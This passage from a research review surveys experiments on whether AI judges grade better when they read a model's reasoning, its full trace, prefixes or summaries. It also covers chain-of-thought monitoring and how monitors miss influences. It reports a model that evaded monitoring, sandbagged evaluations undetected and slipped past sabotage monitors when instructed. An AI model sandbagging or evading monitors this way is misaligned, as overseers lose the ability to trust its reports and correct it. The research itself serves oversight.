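| GLM-4-32B | 52.0 → 35.8 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 87.6 → 95.0 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
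| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4 → 52.8 | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 44.0 → 83.8 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 91.0 → 92.4 | 0.66 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.62 | 93.2 → 94.4 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 0.81 → 0.74 | (inconsistent data) | 66.0 → 70.0 | 0.68 → 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy falls in 25 of the 29 comparisons. On GSM8K, agreement rises for all ten judges, but balanced accuracy rises for only three. The smaller changes on GSM8K could be due to chance because there are only 30 wrong answers.

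The strong judges lose accuracy in a different way from the weak ones. On NQ, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 81 more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning and rejected 40 more right ones. Its agreement rose by eight points because 384 of the 500 answers were wrong, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9 to 44 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only judge that improved on both measures on NQ, and its gain in balanced accuracy was less than three points, which is within the sampling error.

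### When the judge is weaker than the model

Qwen3-8B is among the smallest models in the study, so few of the judges in that table are weaker than the model they score. DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, which six judges marked, provide a better test. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4 per cent of its NQ questions correctly, compared with 23.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 31.2 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

| Judge | NQ, wrong answers flagged (%) | NQ, right answers passed (%) | NQ, balanced accuracy | GSM8K, agreement (%) | GSM8K, balanced accuracy |
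|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77 → 9 | 74 → 98 | 0.76 → 0.54 | 56.0 → 92.6 | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70 → 7 | 82 → 98 | 0.76 → 0.52 | 63.4 → 94.4 | 0.66 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 → 2 | 92 → 99 | 0.79 → 0.51 | 51.8 → 94.2 | 0.51 → 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 83 → 13 | 94 → 97 | 0.88 → 0.55 | 66.4 → 95.0 | 0.72 → 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82 → 6 | 78 → 98 | 0.80 → 0.52 | 64.0 → 95.0 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
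| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 → 37 | 92 → 78 | 0.90 → 0.57 | 58.6 → 87.6 | 0.72 → 0.81 |

On NQ, all six judges could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well without the reasoning, but even the stronger ones dropped close to chance once they read it. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell by only one or two points when it read the reasoning of any of the three Qwen3 models, but by 34 points when it read DeepSeek-V3.1's. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. They did not test this by measuring plausibility or rewriting the reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only large generator in the study, so some other feature of its writing could be the cause.

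Claude Sonnet 4.5 did benefit from seeing the reasoning on GSM8K. It passed 88 per cent of the right answers, up from 57 per cent with the answer alone, and flagged 16 of the 22 wrong ones, down from 19. Judges in this experiment could not write out their own calculations, so they had difficulty checking a number until the trace showed them the steps. Qwen3-8B saw the same steps but passed nearly every answer.

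In a further check on MATH500, Tu and colleagues selected 70 right and 70 wrong answers, all by Qwen3-8B, so that agreement and balanced accuracy are equal. Reading the reasoning lowered accuracy from 68 to 58 per cent for Qwen3-8B as judge, from 80 to 56 for Qwen3-14B and from 96 to 90 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each lost about two points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 53 to 64 per cent, but this gain is doubtful because the reported counts conflict. With the reasoning, it marked 49 of the 70 wrong answers in this subset as correct, but only 25 of the 76 wrong answers in the full set of 500 questions.

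### Why weak judges accept wrong answers

On NQ, reading the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept wrong answers that it had correctly rejected. These made up 34 per cent of all answers, compared with 0.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the wrong answers concerned a music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The trace placed the song on the wrong album near the start, but the story that followed, about a fan who appeared in the video, was consistent enough that a reader who didn't know the facts would have had no reason to object.

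Tu and colleagues edited reasoning traces to find out what in them was persuading the judges. The traces came from Qwen3-8B, on a set of NQ questions where 44.8 per cent of its answers were right. In one version they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the number of days the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, which interrupted the reasoning without removing any of it. In other versions they made some or all of the four statements false. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge passed.

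| Judge | Answer alone | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | One false statement, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

When Qwen3-8B was the judge, adding four irrelevant statements to the start of the trace eliminated the increase in acceptance. The edited trace still contained every argument for the answer, so the judge must have been relying heavily on how smoothly the text read. Making one of the statements false lowered its pass rate by only another two points, but making three or four false lowered it to about 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B hardly reacted to any of the edits, which suggests that the presence of a trace was almost enough to increase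 this judge's acceptance.

The strong judges reacted more, but they did not mark well either. Of the 500 answers, 224 were right. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 122 with the original reasoning, but only 5 when the reasoning began with the true statements, which were irrelevant to every answer. The study reports only pass rates for the edited traces, so balanced accuracy cannot be calculated from them.

The same statements had much less effect at the end of a trace than at the start, except on DeepSeek-V3.1, which rejected nearly everything in both cases. If genuine errors also have less effect near the end, a judge might overlook a late mistake even after reading the whole trace.

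### More lenient, or worse at telling right from wrong?

A judge that starts passing more answers, right and wrong alike, can lose balanced accuracy even if it still ranks answers as well as before. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures this leniency separately from how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The second measure, called d′, is 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart.

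Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges this way on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, supplied 96 wrong and 84 right answers. Each judge saw the image and the answer, either with or without GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The judges were more lenient on average when they saw the reasoning. They rejected 29 per cent of the wrong answers, down from 42 per cent without it, and 12 per cent of the right ones, down from 23 per cent. Balanced accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to about 0.58, and d′ showed no clear change.

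Four of the judges were weaker than GPT-5.4 mini, the model they scored. They answered 38 to 43 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 mini answered 52 per cent. Their mean balanced accuracy works out at 0.57 both with and without the reasoning, although InternVL3.5-8B lost eight points and Gemma 3-27B gained eight.

Unlike in the other experiment, the judges that Tu and colleagues tested on DeepSeek-V3.1's NQ answers also discriminated less well after reading the reasoning. The d′ calculated from their error rates falls from about 1.4 to 0.8 for Qwen3-8B and from 2.5 to 0.7 for GPT-4o. These figures are rough because the judges flagged so few answers after reading the reasoning, but greater leniency alone wouldn't produce drops that large. The image in the other experiment may explain the difference, since it gives the judge some evidence that doesn't come from the scored model.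 When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones, discrimination got worse in 40 of 44 comparisons.

In their controls, explanations with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. Like the irrelevant statements on NQ, these texts did not support the answer. Judges became more lenient only when the text fitted the answer, whether or not the answer was right. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as a plain justification.

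Persuasive explanations misled judges less when the judges knew the answer. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges could answer correctly 93 per cent of the time, the explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 per cent. Explanations also raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, instead of giving one immediately as in the NQ experiment. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before marking, raised the average share of wrong answers they rejected, though the benefit varied a lot between models.

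### Detecting a behaviour

Research on monitoring gives a much more favourable picture of full access. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares judges that read a model's reasoning with judges that see only its actions and final outputs. The judge has to detect some property of the model's behaviour, and correctness is usually beside the point. The suite has 13 evaluations of three types:

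- In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the judge has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- In process evaluations, the task has only a few possible solution paths, for example because a proof needs one of certain theorems, and the judge has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property evaluations, researchers can measure a property of the output directly, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the judge has to predict it.

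The score is the product of sensitivity and specificity, which is the square of their geometric mean. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and one that guesses at random scores 0.25, so a judge can't do well just by matching the base rate.

In almost every setting, judges that read the reasoning did substantially better than judges that saw only actions and outputs. One exception to the generally good results was Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. In that test, even the reasoning revealed little.

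OpenAI also varied the judge. When different models monitored GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable ones were generally more accurate, and reasoning models improved when they thought for longer. With o4-mini as the scored model, this extra thinking helped more if the judge could read the reasoning than if it saw only actions and outputs. So a judge that thinks only briefly may gain less from seeing the full reasoning than the same judge thinking for longer. OpenAI didn't isolate judges that are worse at the task than the scored model, or test judges that saw only part of the reasoning.

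Follow-up questions can give a judge information that the full trace lacks. OpenAI asked models questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint, and showed the judge the reasoning they produced in response. The judge became more accurate, and its accuracy rose further when the researchers repeated the question and showed it all the new traces. Showing only the model's replies helped less. These preliminary results suggest that accuracy can level off by the end of one trace because of what the model happened to write down.

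Reading the reasoning helps judges partly because the outputs reveal so little. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Judges that saw only actions did much worse than judges that read the reasoning, and on some tasks the gap widened as the number of passes increased. In selected examples from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the final answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue that had influenced them, although the reasoning still mentioned it.

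### Why the two kinds of result differ

A model that makes an honest mistake usually argues for its wrong answer much as it would for a right one. Suppose that 98 per cent of right answers and 95 per cent of wrong answers come with fluent reasoning. A judge that notices only the fluency should multiply its odds that the answer is right by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which barely changes them. The judges in these experiments often treated fluency as strong evidence that the answer was right.

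Detecting a behaviour is easier if the model writes down what it is doing. Suppose a model mentions relying on a hint in 60 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer and in 2 per cent of the others. A judge that finds such a mention should multiply by 30 its odds that the hint changed the answer. The judge can recognise such a mention without knowing the answer to the question.

If the model in the ball problem writes that it is guessing a constant, a weak judge can easily notice, but the judge has to know the correct constant to mark the distance as wrong.

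The comparisons also start from different places. When a judge marks a factual answer, it may already know the fact, so the answer alone can support a good verdict and the trace has room to do harm. When it has to work out why a model chose an answer, the answer alone may contain no evidence at all. (A reference answer changes the first case, since the judge no longer needs to know the fact.)

Davies and Bearman warn that rationalisations or biased reasoning can mislead a judge looking for harmful behaviour, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. They recommend that developers include such a case when they measure uplift. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now publish comparisons of judges with and without access to the reasoning, but they use different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare.

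### When the full trace leaves out the reason

A judge can detect something from a trace only if the trace contains evidence of it. Emmons and colleagues state this as a requirement that, whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part must appear in a form the judge can read. One hopeful argument is that a model that can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning will have to reveal what influenced it.

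Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that argument on four open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. The models diagnosed thyroid conditions, chose among 48 other diagnoses, and guessed an athlete's Olympic sport. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without it. This rules out cases where the model had already settled on the answer and wrote the reasoning to justify it.

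For each case they removed one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 traces with the fact and 1,000 without. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the fact and 40 per cent without it, then the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses:

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

If only 5 per cent of the correct responses use the fact in their reasoning, the monitorability score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The score can't exceed 1. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the traces and labelled each fact as either used in the reasoning or merely repeated from the prompt. Its labels matched the researchers' in 93 to 95 per cent of the cases they checked.

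With Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct responses in which the reasoning was necessary. A field about treatment with the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its traces, so both scores were close to zero. Sex and age also had low scores on the other diagnostic task.

Such a failure might not weaken the argument if the model did the necessary reasoning first and added the influence of the patient's sex in a separate step at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking traces written without the fact and inserting it at the point where the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the total effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning without appearing in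 the text. They expect traces to reveal more when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps devoted to it, but they did not test this.

A stronger judge would not solve this problem by reading more carefully, because the text doesn't contain the reason. The experiment is limited evidence about safety, since the influences were harmless and the models were fairly small. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that claimed to use every fact in the prompt would get full marks.

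OpenAI's results since 2025 show that the benefit of full access can shrink from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the judge had the full context.

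## Experiments that show judges part of the reasoning: prefixes, single steps and summaries

No published study appears to plot how a weaker judge's accuracy changes as it sees more of the reasoning, so the evidence on the shape of that curve is indirect. Several experiments cut traces short, but most measure how early a reader can predict the final answer. Others use single steps, summaries or half-finished responses.

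### Predicting the answer from a growing prefix

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closest to drawing a disclosure curve in *Reasoning Theater*. They collected reasoning traces from two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, and gave increasingly long prefixes of each trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This judge had to name the option the model had settled on, or reply "N/A" if the prefix did not show one.

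The researchers predicted the same answer in two other ways. In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model that wrote it choose an option immediately. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

The results depended on the type of question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually as the trace went on. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the judge was much less accurate at first but caught up quickly. In one example about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, and it did not change as the model went through all four options three times.

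Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the slopes of the probe's and the judge's accuracy curves. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the two values were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Two features of the set-up affect the shape of the judge's curve. The "N/A" option discouraged the judge from solving the question itself, but it also let a judge with a good guess withhold it, so low early accuracy partly reflects caution. A trace also usually states its answer before it ends, so a judge that understood none of the reasoning could copy the answer, and its curve would level off near 100 per cent.

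### When the model's answer stops changing

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used forced answering to test whether models rely on the reasoning they write. If a model gives the same answer after half its trace as it does after the full trace, the second half probably did not change the answer.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, applied the method to five open-weight models on 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. They stopped each trace after a set number of tokens and scored the answer that the model then gave against the correct one. If a trace had already finished, they kept its normal answer. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, the later tokens added much less than the early ones:

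| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | Answers correct (%) | Gain per extra 1,000 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4 | |
| 512 | 60.0 | 18.8 |
| 2,048 | 70.8 | 7.0 |
| 8,192 | 76.6 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 76.8 | |

Much of this flattening occurs because traces end before the token limit. In a related experiment on the same questions, Qwen3-14B's median trace was 1,083 tokens long, so a limit of 2,048 left most traces uncut. The curves for the gpt-oss models, whose traces were shorter, levelled off by 2,048 tokens. An average curve can therefore go flat even when judges still need the remaining steps of the few unfinished traces.

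Among unfinished traces alone, accuracy stayed flat or fluctuated even where the overall curve was rising. This subset has a different bias, however, because harder questions tend to have longer traces. Plotting accuracy against the fraction of each trace shown would avoid mixing finished and unfinished traces, but a judge scoring a trace in real time can't calculate that fraction.

The prefixes contained information specific to each question. When Carlon and colleagues replaced a prefix with equally long reasoning from another question, accuracy fell by about 18 points for both models. However, the models often put most of their probability on an early answer even when it was wrong, so high confidence at the cut-off is a poor sign that it is safe to stop reading.

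A prefix of a long trace can also be less useful than a complete short one. Carlon and colleagues compared the two using the gpt-oss models, which have a setting for reasoning effort. Answers from finished low- or medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort traces cut to the same length. A judge that can read only a fixed number of tokens might likewise do better with a short finished trace, but the experiment measured only how well the models answered from their own reasoning.

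In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared, at each step, whether a model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether its reasoning trace had stated that answer yet. They counted a model as committed if its internal state gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven tests, the two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps, with averages for single models and tests ranging from 4 to 92 per cent.

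In 58.0 per cent of the detected mismatches, the internal signal hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps left final-answer accuracy essentially unchanged, and cutting traces short also indicated that much of this text had no effect on the answer. The threshold of 0.3 is well short of certainty, but the agreement figures were stable for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5.

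Reasoning that no longer affects the model's answer can still help a judge. Suppose the model in the ball problem reaches its final distance in step 5 and checks its units and algebra in the next five steps. Cutting those five steps would leave the boxed answer the same, but it would remove the lines where a weaker judge could most easily follow the calculation. So even when a truncation test shows that the model's answer stops changing after a certain step, the judge's accuracy may still improve with later steps.

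### Knowing which answer is coming and knowing whether it is right

A judge that reads the first four steps of the ball problem can work out the rest of the algebra and predict the boxed distance exactly, but it can't detect that the distance will be too short without the correct moment of inertia for a solid ball.

A judge may predict a model's answers well and still mark its solutions poorly, as an invented example shows. The judge can answer 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions by itself, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, independently of the model's. It predicts the model's answer from a prefix and passes the solution if the prediction matches its own answer. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50 if it predicts at random, 0.59 if it predicts correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 0.60 if it predicts perfectly. A steep curve for prediction, like the one Boppana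 and colleagues plotted, could therefore correspond to a nearly flat curve for marking.

Some probes try to predict whether the answer will be right. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, such as a right answer, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means negative items tend to score higher than positive ones. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

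David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on two 8-billion-parameter models as they solved 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76 per cent. Predictions from the length of the prefix and the model's uncertainty about its next token reached an AUROC of at most 0.59, after eight tokens.

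The probe may mostly have detected how hard the problem was. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. A rule that passed every easy problem and flagged every hard one would be right 76.5 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.77, without reading any reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, both better than chance. But each group still contained two levels of difficulty, so difficulty could account for some of that accuracy too.

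After 32 tokens the AUROC within the groups reached 0.84 and 0.76, and the probe's accuracy within each group then stayed nearly constant. This plateau comes very early, but the probe had access to the model's activations. David also limited each response to 512 tokens, so some hard problems may have counted as wrong because the model ran out of tokens. A probe could predict those failures from the difficulty alone.

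### Finding the steps that decide the answer

If a judge can read only a few steps, someone has to choose which ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured which steps the model depends on, then tested whether judges could identify them from the text.

They defined the importance of a step *a*, written after a prefix *s*, as its advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

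Here *V* is the probability that the model reaches a given final answer if it continues from the prefix, and *Q* is the same probability once the step is added. In most of the analysis, the given answer is the one the model originally reached, whether or not it was correct. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible mistake in the position of point A raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent. An earlier step about a possible mistake in setting up the problem was worded similarly but had no effect.

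The researchers estimated these probabilities by restarting the model 50 times from every step. When the probabilities are near 50 per cent, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about ten points. The researchers therefore treated the sequence of estimates as flat stretches separated by jumps, and counted a step as consequential only if it was at least 95 per cent likely to have moved the probability by more than ten points. Relatively few steps met this criterion.

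Judges were poor at finding the consequential steps. More capable models beat a baseline based on how common such steps are, but all fell far short of the ceiling set by noise in the estimates. Du and colleagues then trained a model for the task. It came close to the ceiling on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but recovered only a small part of the available signal on responses that ended in a right one. They concluded that the text only partly reveals which steps matter, though a different reader might recover more than their trained model did.

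A step's importance to the answer is different from its validity. A false claim that the model later corrects may not affect the answer, while the discovery of a sign error is both correct and decisive. A judge can grade a complete solution without knowing which steps influenced the model most. The finding matters more for schemes that show the judge only some of the steps, because a judge that chooses steps by how important they sound will often choose the wrong ones.

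The same measurements give some idea of what an early prefix leaves out. With thinking mode off, only 1 to 3 per cent of the Qwen3 models' wrong responses were likely to end in their eventual wrong answer from the first step onwards. The figure was 12.4 per cent for the one model tested with thinking mode on. In most of the other wrong responses, the wrong answer became likely later, either gradually or in one jump.

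When the final answer was wrong, the steps that stated it were the most likely to be consequential. Du and colleagues suggest that non-thinking models often make up a wrong answer at the very end. A judge that stopped reading before then might correctly detect that the problem was hard, but it could not detect a mistake that the model had not yet made. These results come from mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the timing may differ in larger models.

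### Scoring unfinished responses

Reward models are judges trained to score the quality of responses, and some text-generation methods use their scores before a response is complete. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for partial and complete responses on 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. Squaring these figures shows that the partial score accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the final score after the first block and 94 per cent after the third.

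Near the end of that curve, little text remains that could change the score. But the curve only measures how closely the reward model's early scores match its own final score. A reward model that gave higher scores to longer words would also settle on its final score early, and that score would still be wrong. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a similar, roughly linear relationship between scores for half-finished and finished reasoning steps, which also doesn't show that the scores are correct.

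*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. If a complete response should score 3, training allows its first half to score either 0 or 5, as long as the second half adds 3 or subtracts 2. Researchers therefore need to check whether each reward model's partial scores agree with its final scores.

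In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the gap between partial and final scores for rejected responses shrank rapidly at first and more slowly afterwards. The paper's explanation is that a false statement can appear early, but a needed statement is only certain to be missing once the response ends. Some gap remained even near the end, because the end-of-response token often caused a large jump in the score. A judge marking part of a proof or safety argument would face the same difficulty, since it couldn't know whether a missing case would appear later.

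### When more text does not help the reader

A curve can also stay flat because the judge fails to use what it reads. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this in a simulated workplace. One agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and has orders not to share it, while a second agent keeps asking for it. The judge has to predict whether the first agent's next output will contain the secret, rather than judge whether an answer is correct.

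In one version the first agent was gpt-oss-20b, which writes private reasoning before each output. Two language models read growing prefixes of that reasoning, cut at five evenly spaced points and at the end. If the secret appeared in the reasoning, Raghav hid everything from that point on. Each judge's final score for an output was the highest it gave on any prefix. Of the 1,995 outputs, 121 leaked the secret. One judge, a commercial model called Jev, reached an AUROC of 0.60. The other, GPT-5-nano, reached 0.36, so it tended to rate the leaking outputs as safer than the others. A probe that read the agent's activations at every token of the reasoning reached 0.93.

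Apart from any reasoning hidden from the judges, the probe had two advantages over them. It could use information in the activations that may never have appeared in the text, and Raghav had trained it on labelled examples. Another comparison helps separate these advantages. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases, trained on the same labels, scored 0.86 on the text the agent received before it began to reason. Jev, an untrained judge, scored 0.40 on almost the same text, so it missed useful evidence that the text contained.

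Jev seems to have responded to the pressure agents were under rather than to whether they leaked. Its AUROC on that text was 0.86 when all outputs were compared together, because agents leak more often under some kinds of pressure. Raghav's main measure compares outputs only within the same scenario and round, where the pressure is the same, and Jev's advantage disappeared on that measure. Anwar and colleagues call this elicitation error, and reading further would not necessarily correct it.

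Because Raghav kept only the highest score over the prefixes, these results cannot show how accuracy changed with prefix length. But a separate test with Qwen3-32B as the agent gave the judges three increasing levels of access to the conversation. The judges forecast whether the agent would break its rule, and the table gives their AUROC for predicting a leak in the current round or the next.

| Judge | Agent's actions and posts | Also the other agent's messages | Also unposted text and tool results |
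|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Luna Decisions | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Jev improved when it saw the other agent's messages and barely changed with further context, while the other two judges stayed near chance at every level. The uncertainty is about five points either way, so Jev's last increase could be noise. Qwen3-32B ran without a reasoning trace, so the levels vary the context shown to the judges rather than the amount of reasoning. They still show that the same extra text can help one judge and not another.

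Training may make the problem worse if it moves a model's reasoning away from ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no limit on this drift. In one trace from a small model they trained, the cost of grooming a dog became the cost of the dog. Separate training runs from the same starting model also developed different habits, so even a judge trained on the same tasks might have difficulty following another model's trace. The proof does not establish how much drift occurs in practice, and they acknowledge that some tasks may need very little.

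### Summaries

Very little research measures what a judge loses when it reads a summary instead of a trace. According to Yeadon and colleagues, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?*, using an "observability ladder". The value added by summaries and by traces depended on whether the reader could see the prompt and on how strong the reader was, so a single curve for summaries would hide these differences. One possible reason is that a strong reader with the prompt can work out much of the answer itself, while a reader without the prompt may first have to work out the question from the summary.

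For human readers, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, found that summaries left performance at the level of the answer alone.

*Reasoning Theater* gives some support to Li and colleagues' earlier concern that summaries drop hesitation and backtracking. Of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, Boppana and colleagues identified 215 in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90 per cent. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0 per cent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 per cent in the others. The model was therefore more likely to be actually uncertain when it wrote that it was having second thoughts.

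The link was much less reliable within a response. Changes in the probe's confidence did not consistently occur near the steps where the model expressed doubt, and the pattern varied with the model and dataset. The researchers did not test whether reading the expressions of doubt made a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Choosing a cut-off with a controlled error rate

A judge could keep a trace up to the first step that looks risky, instead of cutting it at a fixed length. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CROP that sets the threshold for "risky" so that few of the retained prefixes contain an error. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns uncalibrated scores into decisions with a known error rate.

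The method starts with any scorer that gives each step a number, with higher numbers meaning a greater risk of error. For a given threshold, it keeps the longest run of steps from the beginning whose scores all stay at or below that threshold. The researchers then apply it to *n* traces in which annotators have already marked the errors, and choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of retained prefixes containing an error) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

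where α is the acceptable risk. With 199 labelled traces and a risk of 5 per cent, at most nine of the retained prefixes may contain an error. If no threshold meets the condition, the method keeps nothing.

One example is a school arithmetic problem about a boy who has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The trace correctly starts with 90 cards and subtracts the lost ones, and these two steps have risk scores of 0.004 and 0.000. It then gives the new total as 104, which doesn't account for the lost cards, and this step scores 0.473. The threshold is 0.156, so the method keeps the first two steps and sends the rest for repair. On another dataset the threshold is 0.995, and the method keeps a step that scores 0.959. The raw scores are clearly not probabilities, which is why the calibration is necessary.

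The guarantee holds even if the scorer is poor, because a poor scorer leads to shorter prefixes. It requires the new traces to come from the same kind of source as the labelled ones, with the same sort of annotation, so it could fail for a new model or a different subject. It also covers only the errors that annotators mark, and the physics annotations showed that experts often disagree about the exact step where an error occurs.

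The 5 per cent target is a share of all traces, including sound ones, so its strictness depends on how many traces contain errors. If only one trace in ten contains an error, the method can return a contaminated prefix for half of the faulty traces and still meet the target. If fewer than one in twenty contains an error, the method could keep every trace whole and still meet it. A user who wants to catch faulty traces would need a separate target for them.

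Cheung and colleagues compared the method, with risk set at 5 per cent, with one that must accept or reject each trace as a whole. On an arithmetic dataset, the method kept 97.2 per cent of steps, while the whole-trace method kept 95.8 per cent. On GSM8K, the figures were 81.6 and 77.9 per cent, but their margins of error overlap. The retained prefixes also ended closer to the first marked error. When a model used them as a starting point for repair, it produced more correct answers than standard alternatives did on most of the datasets.

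CROP chooses the cut-off after the trace is complete, and its scorer may use the later steps to assess the earlier ones, so it does not necessarily save any reading. It also limits errors in the retained text without measuring how well a weaker judge would mark the solution from that text. (Judging one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, is a different procedure, which Yeadon and colleagues tried on the physics solutions.)

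Accepting a higher risk steadily lengthened the retained prefix with some scorers but barely lengthened it with others. A scorer with a higher AUROC on individual steps sometimes retained less of the trace, because a single false alarm near the beginning discards everything after it.

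## Experiments that give the judge a reference answer or solution

A weaker judge that can't follow a stronger model's reasoning may still grade it accurately if it has a reliable reference. In the ball problem, calculating where the ball lands takes some mechanics, but comparing the boxed distance with an answer key only requires reading two numbers. The answer key can show the judge that the distance is wrong, but not where the error occurred. With a physicist's worked solution, the judge can also notice that the physicist wrote "two fifths" where the model wrote "two thirds", even if it doesn't know what a moment of inertia is.

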